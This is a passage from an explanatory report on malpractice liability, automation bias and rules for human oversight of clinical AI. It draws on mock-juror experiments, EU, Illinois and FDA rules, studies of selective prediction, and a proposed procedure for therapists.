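Jurors became more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. The 33% in the table comes from jurors who were told the false omission rate, the proportion of the AI's "normal" results that are mistaken. Bernstein reports that knowing about AI errors also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the AI. In those cases, the more relevant figure is the proportion of "abnormal" results that are false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI classifies 90% of both kinds of scan correctly. It flags 45 real bleeds and 95 normal scans, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. A juror who hears only that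 the AI is "90% accurate" would not realise that a radiologist who overrules most of these alarms is doing her job well.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 12 of 65 radiologists agreed that false alarms from a brain-bleed tool were acceptably rare.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

Bernstein and others then tested whether a radiologist can protect herself by changing how she works. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read a version of the brain bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

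Among jurors told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient. Among those told that she read it first without the AI and then again with its result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The 95% interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient when the radiologist read the scan only once, but the counts above work out to 41%.

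The single-reading figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier study, and the two-reading figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI. Two readings therefore seem to remove most of the penalty for contradicting the AI. The jurors may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice or for forming her own view first. A version of the study with both readings after the AI's result would show which matters. AJMC (2026) notes that double reading might not reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

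The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the jurors were responding to how the radiologist had worked. Malpractice law combines outcome and process accountability. A lawsuit follows only if a patient is harmed, but the verdict should depend on whether the doctor took reasonable care.

A way of working that impresses jurors may not prevent errors. In a study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists also recorded their own answers before seeing AI advice, but they kept most of their wrong answers when the advice was correct.

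### Advice about treatment

An AI can also recommend a treatment that departs from standard care. Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed such advice would increase their risk of liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this warning in March 2020 and analysed answers from 1,356 US adults.

Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor received an AI recommendation on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or five times as much. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

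Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults. They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| Average rating of the doctor's decision | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Non-standard dose, as AI advised | Non-standard dose, against AI advice |
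|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

When doctors gave the same dose, the AI's support raised their rating by 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose it was, but by only 0.42 points among US adults in 2023. The pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues stress, but the effect was about two-thirds smaller, so neither experiment is a reliable guide to how strongly jurors would react now. Differences in who took part in the two experiments may explain some of the drop.

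Rejecting an AI's unusual advice in favour of standard care didn't protect the doctor. In 2020, US adults rated giving the standard dose against the AI's advice lower than following its advice to give a non-standard dose (4.55 versus 5.09). By 2023, the two ratings were statistically equivalent.

As in the brain bleed case, the AI tends to look right when the doctor rejected it, because the harm followed from her choice. Real lawsuits are skewed in the same way, because a doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be right does not get sued.

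### What courts have decided

There are few legal precedents so far, and mock verdicts do not count as precedents. Real jurors usually hear an expert witness from each side, but participants in the chemotherapy experiments heard none. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That ruling concerns the developer, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a doctor who rejected the tool's output.

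Richard Anderson heads The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States. According to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), he had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits by June 2026. Anderson warns that doctors put themselves at legal risk if they follow AI advice that departs from standard care. The chemotherapy experiments only partly support him. US adults rated doctors who followed such advice below those who gave standard care on the AI's advice, but no lower than those who gave standard care against the AI's advice.

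NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that Sánchez cites.

### When agreeing is safer for the doctor

Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments, and the wrong one would harm the patient equally in either case. The AI recommends one, but she privately favours the other. If p is the probability she gives to the AI being right, her expected costs are:

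expected cost of agreeing = (1 − p) × penalty for an error after agreeing

expected cost of disagreeing = p × penalty for an error after disagreeing

When p is below 50%, the patient does better if the doctor disagrees with the AI. Disagreeing is also better for the doctor if the penalties for the two kinds of error are equal. But suppose the penalties are in proportion to the mock verdicts in the brain bleed case, 50 for an error she shared with the AI and 73 for one she made against its advice. Agreeing then becomes safer for her once p is above 50/(50 + 73), or about 41%.

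If the doctor thinks the AI has a 45% chance of being right, her expected legal risk is 27.5 (0.55 × 50) if she agrees with it and about 33 (0.45 × 73) if she disagrees. Agreeing lowers her legal risk but raises the patient's chance of getting the wrong treatment from 45% to 55%.

This happens only in a narrow range, from 41% to 50%. A doctor who is 70% sure that the AI is wrong should overrule it even if she cares only about the verdict. If reading the scan first lowered the 73 to 53 and left the 50 unchanged, the threshold would rise to about 49%, and the conflict would almost disappear.

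The conflict is much larger when one kind of error is far more likely to lead to a lawsuit. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 patients' X-rays as possible cancer, and a radiologist correctly judges that each flag has only a 2% chance of being right. Suppose also that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as an unneeded scan for the patient, but 100 times as bad for the radiologist.

| Invented costs for 1,000 patients | Order every scan (980 unneeded) | Overrule every flag (20 missed cancers) |
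|---|---|---|
| Cost to patients | 980 | 400 |
| Cost to the radiologist | 980 | 2,000 |

The doctor is better off ordering every scan, even though overruling the AI is better for the patients as a group. Ordering every scan is defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the double-reading study, told Penn State that radiologists are under pressure to go along with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

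Liability can also push doctors towards independent work. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models physicians who either confirm an AI's diagnosis quickly, with 90% accuracy, or make their own more slowly, with 95% accuracy. An error costs 2,000 units, so the slower method saves an average of 100 units per patient, but it takes 60 units of extra effort. Physicians therefore choose it once they bear more than 60% of the cost of errors.

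Xiao's model contains no data from real physicians, and its prediction assumes that physicians face the same penalty for an error whether or not they followed the AI, and that they are more accurate when they work independently. The first assumption fails if jurors punish disagreement with the AI more heavily. The second fails if the AI is more accurate than the physician, as GPT-4 was in the trial by Goh and colleagues. If both fail, greater liability would lead physicians to follow the AI more often, and patients would often benefit.

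### Do doctors defer for legal reasons?

Doctors worry about lawsuits. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, cites a meta-analysis estimating that about three-quarters of physicians worldwide practise some form of defensive medicine. That estimate covers medicine in general, so it doesn't show that doctors defer to AI.

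Three of the 20 professionals interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation. Two others thought AI could help them in court by documenting the reasons for a decision. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* also saw a risk in following AI. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault".

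Radiologists can defer to AI as a form of defensive medicine even when they don't trust it. In the survey of radiologists who used the brain-bleed tool, half trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, but only two of 65 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. A radiologist who is almost certain that a flag is a false alarm may still order a scan, in case she has to explain to a jury why she didn't.

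The closest behavioural evidence is a small experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which radiologists ordered slightly more unnecessary follow-up when they believed the AI's wrong result would stay on file. The radiologists faced no real legal risk, so the experiment may understate the effect.

Doctors might also respond by not consulting the AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes Tinglong Dai's mathematical models of how the risk of lawsuits affects doctors' use of AI. The models predicted that doctors would use AI least when they were unsure of the best treatment. If that is right, fear of lawsuits would keep doctors from using AI in the cases where a second opinion could help most. Like Xiao's prediction, this one comes from a model rather than from observing doctors.

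A better test would give doctors both correct and false flags and randomly vary whether any disagreement stays on record. It would also need to attribute some flags to a colleague, to show whether doctors are more reluctant to contradict a machine than a colleague.

### Expecting doctors to know when the AI is wrong

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a co-author argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that people expect the impossible of physicians who use AI. Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* summarises their reasoning. Hospitals are adopting AI before laws exist to support the doctors who use it, while pressure grows on those doctors to rely on it to prevent errors. When the AI fails, people tend to blame the doctor, who appears to control how she uses it. Doctors therefore have to know when to trust AI and when to override it, even though its creators can't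 fully explain it. Myers calls this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

Patil and her co-authors predict that this expectation will make doctors hesitate and could increase burnout and even errors. They want hospitals to help doctors learn when and how to use AI, rather than focus on individual performance.

Experiments with doctors support the claim that the task is hard. The dermatologists, for example, were no more likely to give up their own answer when contradictory AI advice was right than when it was wrong. The effects on burnout and errors remain predictions. A fair legal standard could require that the doctor had good reasons for her decision, given what she knew, rather than require perfection. The double-reading experiment suggests that jurors consider how a doctor reached her decision.

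In November 2026, the American Medical Association went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. Bettelheim reports that the association wants responsibility to fall on manufacturers and vendors, and on hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. That seems fair when doctors can't check the data behind a recommendation. But broad protection could also give them less reason to check when they can. Physicians who were told that they shared responsibility equally with an AI performed poorly, which gives this concern some support.

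### Liability in psychiatry

Psychiatrists often have less objective evidence than radiologists to cite in their defence. Writing from a European perspective in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient who reports growing suicidal thoughts while an AI system rates the risk as low. No scan can show which is right, and a psychiatrist may discount the patient's account because the score looks more objective. The psychiatrist could face legal trouble for following the score if the patient comes to harm, or for departing from it without recording why.

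Madeira and colleagues argue that fear of liability changes care long before anyone sues. They cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively. Younger and less experienced psychiatrists were more likely to do so, while previous involvement in complaints was not the main difference. This suggests fear of a lawsuit may matter more than experience of one, though the survey wasn't about AI.

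They consider three ways of assigning liability and find each inadequate for psychiatry. Protecting clinicians who reasonably rely on an approved system could encourage automation bias. Holding clinicians fully responsible makes them liable for flaws in systems that developers and hospitals control. Compensating patients from a common fund spares them from proving fault, but gives everyone less reason to prevent harm.

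Madeira and colleagues would instead divide accountability by who could have prevented the harm. Developers would answer for design and testing, hospitals for local checks and training, and clinicians for how they apply an output to a particular patient. If a hospital required psychiatrists to use an opaque suicide-risk tool that it had never tested on its own patients, the main failure would probably not be the psychiatrist's.

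This proposal is not law. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers defective software and recognises psychological harm, but it doesn't cover a clinic's careless use of a sound product. A separate proposal would have made it easier to bring negligence claims over AI, but the European Commission listed it for withdrawal, so those claims still depend on each country's law. Complying with AI regulations doesn't decide these claims, since a psychiatrist can use an approved tool negligently or have good reason to override it.

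For high-stakes decisions such as compulsory admission, Madeira and colleagues want clinicians to record their reasons both when they follow an AI's output and when they override it. Psychiatrists could then no longer avoid paperwork by accepting the AI's score. But agreeing with the AI would still be legally safer if courts still treated errors made against its advice more harshly, and the written record would make the disagreement easier to prove.

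## Rules and working methods for human oversight of clinical AI

Courts examine how a doctor used AI only after a patient has been harmed. Regulators and professional bodies can act earlier by deciding who must check an AI system's output and what that person must be able to do. Their rules contain much less about how to check it. Researchers have tested two possible methods: having people judge a case before they see the AI's output, and withholding that output when it is likely to be wrong.

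### What EU law requires

The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to build systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions.

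Awareness of automation bias offers limited protection, as physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI critically still did worse when the AI's recommendations contained errors. Working conditions matter too, and developers control few of them. For example, a hospital decides how many patients a psychiatrist sees in an afternoon. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on developers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The Act does require organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time for checking a case.

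Compliance is also hard to assess. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise automation bias. A button for overruling a suicide-risk score does little good if psychiatrists don't press it when the score is wrong, so a regulator could ask how often clinicians reject a system's wrong outputs and how often they accept its right ones, as Schemmer and colleagues do with their reliance rates.

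Developers do not have to meet these requirements yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment in force since July 2026, gave them more time, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces both dates to the Act's new Article 113.

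The date for most clinical AI is therefore 2 August 2028. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, explains that AI software is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. This covers most software for diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support. The earlier date can still apply in healthcare, because the Act's list of stand-alone systems includes those that triage emergency patients.

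These duties may not cover some clinical software. Manufacturers can certify certain low-risk devices themselves, and those devices may fall outside the high-risk rules. A tool that only drafts session notes may not count as a medical device, even though an omission in a note can mislead the next therapist. Cooley also points out that developers can keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the deadline if they don't significantly change its design.

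The requirements may also change before 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that it can limit the Act's duties there. It can limit Article 14 in this way, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Taylor Wessing describes a separate proposal that would make medical-device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. The amendment has also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level of it.

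### Illinois and the FDA

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks, such as preparing notes. If they record or transcribe a session for a supporting task, they must first inform the client in writing and obtain consent.

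Illinois law requires therapists to review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation that AI generates, and they remain fully responsible for the AI's output. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. But the law doesn't specify what a review involves. A therapist could read an AI-generated plan for treating depression before forming her own view, find nothing wrong with it and approve it without considering any other explanation for the client's problems.

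Federal law in the United States exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, the software must be for health professionals and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. An AI that reads chest X-rays is therefore a device, while one that suggests antidepressants from a patient's written record may be exempt.

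The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under the revised version, it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The experiments don't suggest that this change makes the software more dangerous. Critical care physicians who saw one recommended treatment chose well at least as often as those who saw several, and radiologists who saw a ranked list from GPT-4 often agreed with it when the first entry was wrong.

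The condition about independent review is more questionable as a safeguard. It lets a clinician examine the reasons for a recommendation but doesn't ensure that she will. Skitka's students could check the gauges at any time but often didn't. A clinician who reads the reasons may also find wrong advice more convincing, as the medical students did in Khanna and colleagues' experiment.

### Loosening review in stages

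Utah has set a schedule for reducing human review of an AI system as it is used for more patients. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

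The schedule concentrates physicians' time on the period when they know least about the system. But reviewing 100 patients can reveal only fairly common errors. If physicians found no serious errors among them, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. If they found none among 500, it could be as high as 0.6%.

Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error, which is unlikely given how often doctors accept wrong advice. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 4% of prescriptions and the physicians notice half of those errors. They would then have a 13% chance of finding none in the first 100 prescriptions. A service could measure how many errors its reviewers miss by mixing deliberately wrong prescriptions for invented patients into the ones they check.

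A weekly sample can miss errors even if the reviewer is perfect. If the AI issued 200 prescriptions in a week and four were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of the four only about 35% of the time. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be a weak safeguard for suicide-risk assessments, where one missed case can be fatal and the reviewer may have no clear standard for judging the AI's answer.

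### Guidance for psychotherapists

The most detailed recent advice for therapists comes from a work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the American Psychological Association (APA). The advice is neither APA policy nor a practice guideline. In *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026) recommend that psychologists reason independently before consulting AI whenever feasible, verify its output, protect confidentiality, and review AI-assisted documentation before it enters a client's record.

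Cooper and colleagues don't think awareness of the risks is enough, and they cite the trial of AI-trained physicians as evidence. They want safeguards built into the way psychologists work, beginning with independent reasoning. They also advise psychologists to analyse AI-generated text critically instead of treating it as a draft that needs light editing.

A good argument for clinicians forming their own view before reading an AI's output is that it helps them notice omissions. A psychologist checking an AI-generated summary can compare each statement with the record, but she won't notice a missing fact unless she already has some idea of what should be there. The report recommends that AI summaries link back to the relevant part of the chart or transcript. These links make it easier to catch an invented symptom, but they don't help with an omitted one because the summary has no sentence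 about it to link from.

The work group holds the psychologist finally responsible for clinical decisions. In *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models*, Cross, Titov and colleagues (2026) propose dividing therapy work between AI and therapists, and they also leave clinical judgement under uncertainty to the therapist. But they argue that accountability should extend to services, developers and regulators when therapists are short of time, are prone to automation bias or lack the authority to challenge an AI. Their framework draws on theory and clinical experience and is still untested. The point about time seems right, though, because it is hard for therapists to reason independently, as their clinic expects, when it books their clients back to back.

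### Judging before seeing the AI's view

The evidence that advising people to think first improves their final decisions is weak. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this advice with members of the public who judged criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 participants in Spain each read three cases with witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

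Half the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement. The others judged the case first and then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. Everyone rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Saw the AI's rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

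The large difference in the top row is between people who had already seen the wrong rating and people who hadn't, so it is evidence that wrong advice does harm. Whether judging first protects people depends on their decisions after seeing the advice, and those differed by only nine points. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to 25 points, so the result is consistent with both a substantial benefit and no benefit.

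A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, was less encouraging. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. Participants who judged first were again more accurate before they saw its ratings. But after seeing the ratings, 31.3% of them answered all three of those cases correctly, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI's rating first. The interval around that difference runs from about −9 to 13 percentage points.

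Few participants adopted the AI's wrong rating. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did, while 58 answered correctly. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. The AI's error seems to have made most people who answered incorrectly unsure, rather than convincing them. A clinician can likewise soften a correct diagnosis after an AI disagrees, and a study that counted only full agreement with the AI would miss this.

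The layout of the task may also have weakened the benefit of judging first. On the final screen, participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, so they started from the AI's view even if they had just recorded their own. Asking them to keep or change their own answer might have protected them better. But committing first may preserve bad judgements as well as good ones, since the dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues mostly kept their first answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

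Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person decide first, the AI then offer a second opinion, and another person or a committee examine any disagreement. Neither experiment tested this arrangement. It would also miss cases in which the clinician and the AI agree on the wrong answer.

Even if judging first doesn't protect a decision, it leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's view. A hospital can use these records to count how often doctors then change their minds and, where the right answer later becomes known, to check whether the changes helped.

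### When the AI stays silent

An AI system that can identify its own doubtful predictions could hide them and leave those decisions to the clinician. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. Developers have usually evaluated it by simulation, assuming that clinicians decide as they would without AI whenever the system shows no prediction.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians. The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination of these. For each patient, they decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

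Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one condition. Some clinicians, chosen at random, saw all its predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide. About 11% of the predictions they hid were correct, because no real system would detect its own errors perfectly.

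| Treatment decisions on the affected conditions | Correct | Unneeded treatment given | Needed treatment missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to the level without AI, but missed treatment stayed about 11 points above that level. Overall accuracy was five points higher than when wrong predictions were shown, but the researchers compared the two conditions only with working without AI, not with each other. Accuracy with predictions withheld was seven points lower than without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

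Clinicians missed needed treatment about as often when the AI withheld wrong predictions as when it showed them, so withholding them did not remove this harm. Missed treatment rose in both groups compared with the cases without AI, but tiredness may have contributed because those cases always came first.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Before starting, the clinicians had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but people can confirm this and still draw the wrong inference. The predictions that remained on screen may also have drawn their attention. A doctor who sees a prediction that heart failure is likely may treat it and stop considering pneumonia.

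This resembles an omission error, except that the system shows it has withheld an answer. In mental health care, software might report probable depression but withhold an uncertain estimate of suicide risk. A therapist who takes the missing estimate as reassurance could fail to ask about suicide. A clearer message might be "Suicide risk not assessed: ask the patient directly", but the experiment did not test such a message.

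Experience with decision-support tools may help. When the AI gave no prompt, missed treatment rose by two points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 points among the rest. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues didn't test the difference statistically.

Selective prediction can still be worthwhile if the predictions the AI does show help enough. If withholding a prediction lowers accuracy by seven points, as in the experiment, and the AI withholds predictions for one condition in five, the average loss is 1.4 points. To match the accuracy reached without AI, its predictions would have to raise accuracy on the other four conditions by about 1.8 points. A real system would also show some wrong predictions, and any accuracy lost to them would have to be subtracted from the gain.

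### How silence affects later advice

When an AI sometimes withholds advice, people may also respond differently to the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 people making eight personal-finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. For the other, the AI withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers recorded how often participants switched to the recommended option.

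People who rated themselves as financially skilled accepted 53.3% of the AI's later advice if it had sometimes given no advice earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Everyone else accepted 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in effect between the two groups was statistically significant.

The selective AI seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest. Among those whose first answers were wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% during the experiment when the AI always advised, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes gave no advice. These experts also reported less mental effort with the selective AI. Wolczynski and colleagues treat the lower effort as the explanation, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of extra acceptance.

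The comparison also did not isolate the effect of withholding advice. When the selective AI gave none, the constant one recommended a particular good option, even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. Such pointless advice could have tired the experts more than useful advice would.

For clinicians who ignore too much good advice, as the dermatologists did, an AI might be more persuasive if it gave advice less often. But all the advice in this experiment was sound, so the experiment can't show whether people who become more receptive also accept more bad advice. The "experts" were members of the public who rated their own skill highly, and their accuracy didn't predict how they responded when the AI gave no advice. A very confident therapist with average judgement might respond the same way.

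### Planning a therapy session

Having clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's is easier to apply to X-rays than to psychotherapy. An X-ray contains the same evidence whoever reads it first, and a later scan or biopsy may settle the diagnosis. A therapist gets much of her evidence by asking questions, so recording her view first may make her more likely to ask questions that confirm it. The client's progress doesn't clearly show whether the therapist's formulation was right, because people can improve for reasons unrelated to it.

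In the procedure below, the therapist therefore states before the session what would count against each explanation. The procedure is an untested proposal.

Suppose a therapist is planning her third session with a doctoral student whose intake form reads "probable depression". The student sleeps badly, has missed two deadlines and leaves her professor's emails unopened for days.

**The therapist records a formulation before opening the AI tool.** She writes that depression has drained the student's energy and interest, so the student can't start her work, and each missed deadline lowers her mood further. She puts her confidence in this at 70% and notes that the idea of depression came from the intake form. Writing the formulation first doesn't make her independent of the form, but the note reminds her and later readers where the hypothesis came from.

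**Viewing the AI's formulation.** The clinician gives an approved tool her notes of what the student said, without the intake diagnosis or her own formulation. Cross and colleagues warn that language models tend to agree with users and selectively confirm their views, so a model given her view may repeat it. The AI suggests that the student avoids work her professor will judge because she fears criticism, and that avoiding it brings relief for a day or two before the growing backlog makes her miserable.

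Both explanations predict missed deadlines, unopened emails and low mood, so the therapist names an observation that would count against each, looking for things that only one of them predicts.

| Formulation | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Depression has drained her energy and interest | She spends whole evenings absorbed in a hobby that nobody will assess |
| She fears criticism | She also puts off things she used to enjoy and that nobody will judge |

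She then plans a question that doesn't favour either answer: "What did you put off last week, and what did you get round to?" If the student mentions only her thesis, the therapist can ask how she spent an evening when she had no work to do.

The therapist can use invented numbers to see how much the answer should change her confidence. Suppose that 20% of students with depression would describe an absorbing hobby, compared with 70% of those with the other problem. If these were the only two explanations, hearing about one should lower her confidence in depression from 70% to 40%. Hearing that the student has lost interest in everything should raise it to about 86%. If she would stay at 70% whatever the student said, she has chosen a poor question or isn't prepared to change her mind.

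The answer also affects treatment. A therapist who still favours depression might help the student plan activities she used to enjoy. If fear of criticism seems more likely, the therapist might suggest that the student send the professor an imperfect draft to see what happens. Both explanations could be true, and so could a third, such as ADHD. The therapist should ask about suicidal thoughts whichever explanation she prefers, because neither rules them out.

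Naming an observation that would count against a diagnosis matters most when the AI agrees with the clinician, because no disagreement then makes her stop and think. If she suspected depression and the AI also suggested it, she would still have to name something that would count against depression, and then ask about it.

After the session, she records what the student said and her updated confidence before consulting the AI again. This gives her some of the quick feedback that therapy otherwise lacks. She may never learn whether "depression" was the correct explanation, but she can find out within a week whether the student behaved as she would expect if it were. Over many clients, she could check whether the predictions she made with 70% confidence came true about 70% of the time.

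A supervisor can also review the written plan as well as the final diagnosis, and ask what would have changed the therapist's mind and whether she looked for it. Research on accountability suggests that the therapist should know about this review in advance, and that the supervisor should withhold her own opinion until the therapist has explained hers.

At five minutes per client, the procedure would take a therapist with 25 sessions a week about two hours, so she might use it only for new clients and for treatments that have stalled. It can also become a formality, because a therapist who doesn't want to be wrong can name an observation she is sure she will never make, such as a depressed client who has never once felt sad.

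Writing down a formulation could also do harm if it makes the therapist defend it. Researchers could test this with actors who play clients with fixed histories, so that each case has a known answer. Some therapists would see the AI's formulation first, some would record their own first, and some would follow the whole procedure. The AI's formulation would be misleading in half the cases. Recordings of the sessions would show which therapists asked questions that could distinguish between the explanations, and whether they changed their minds when the answers contradicted their formulation.
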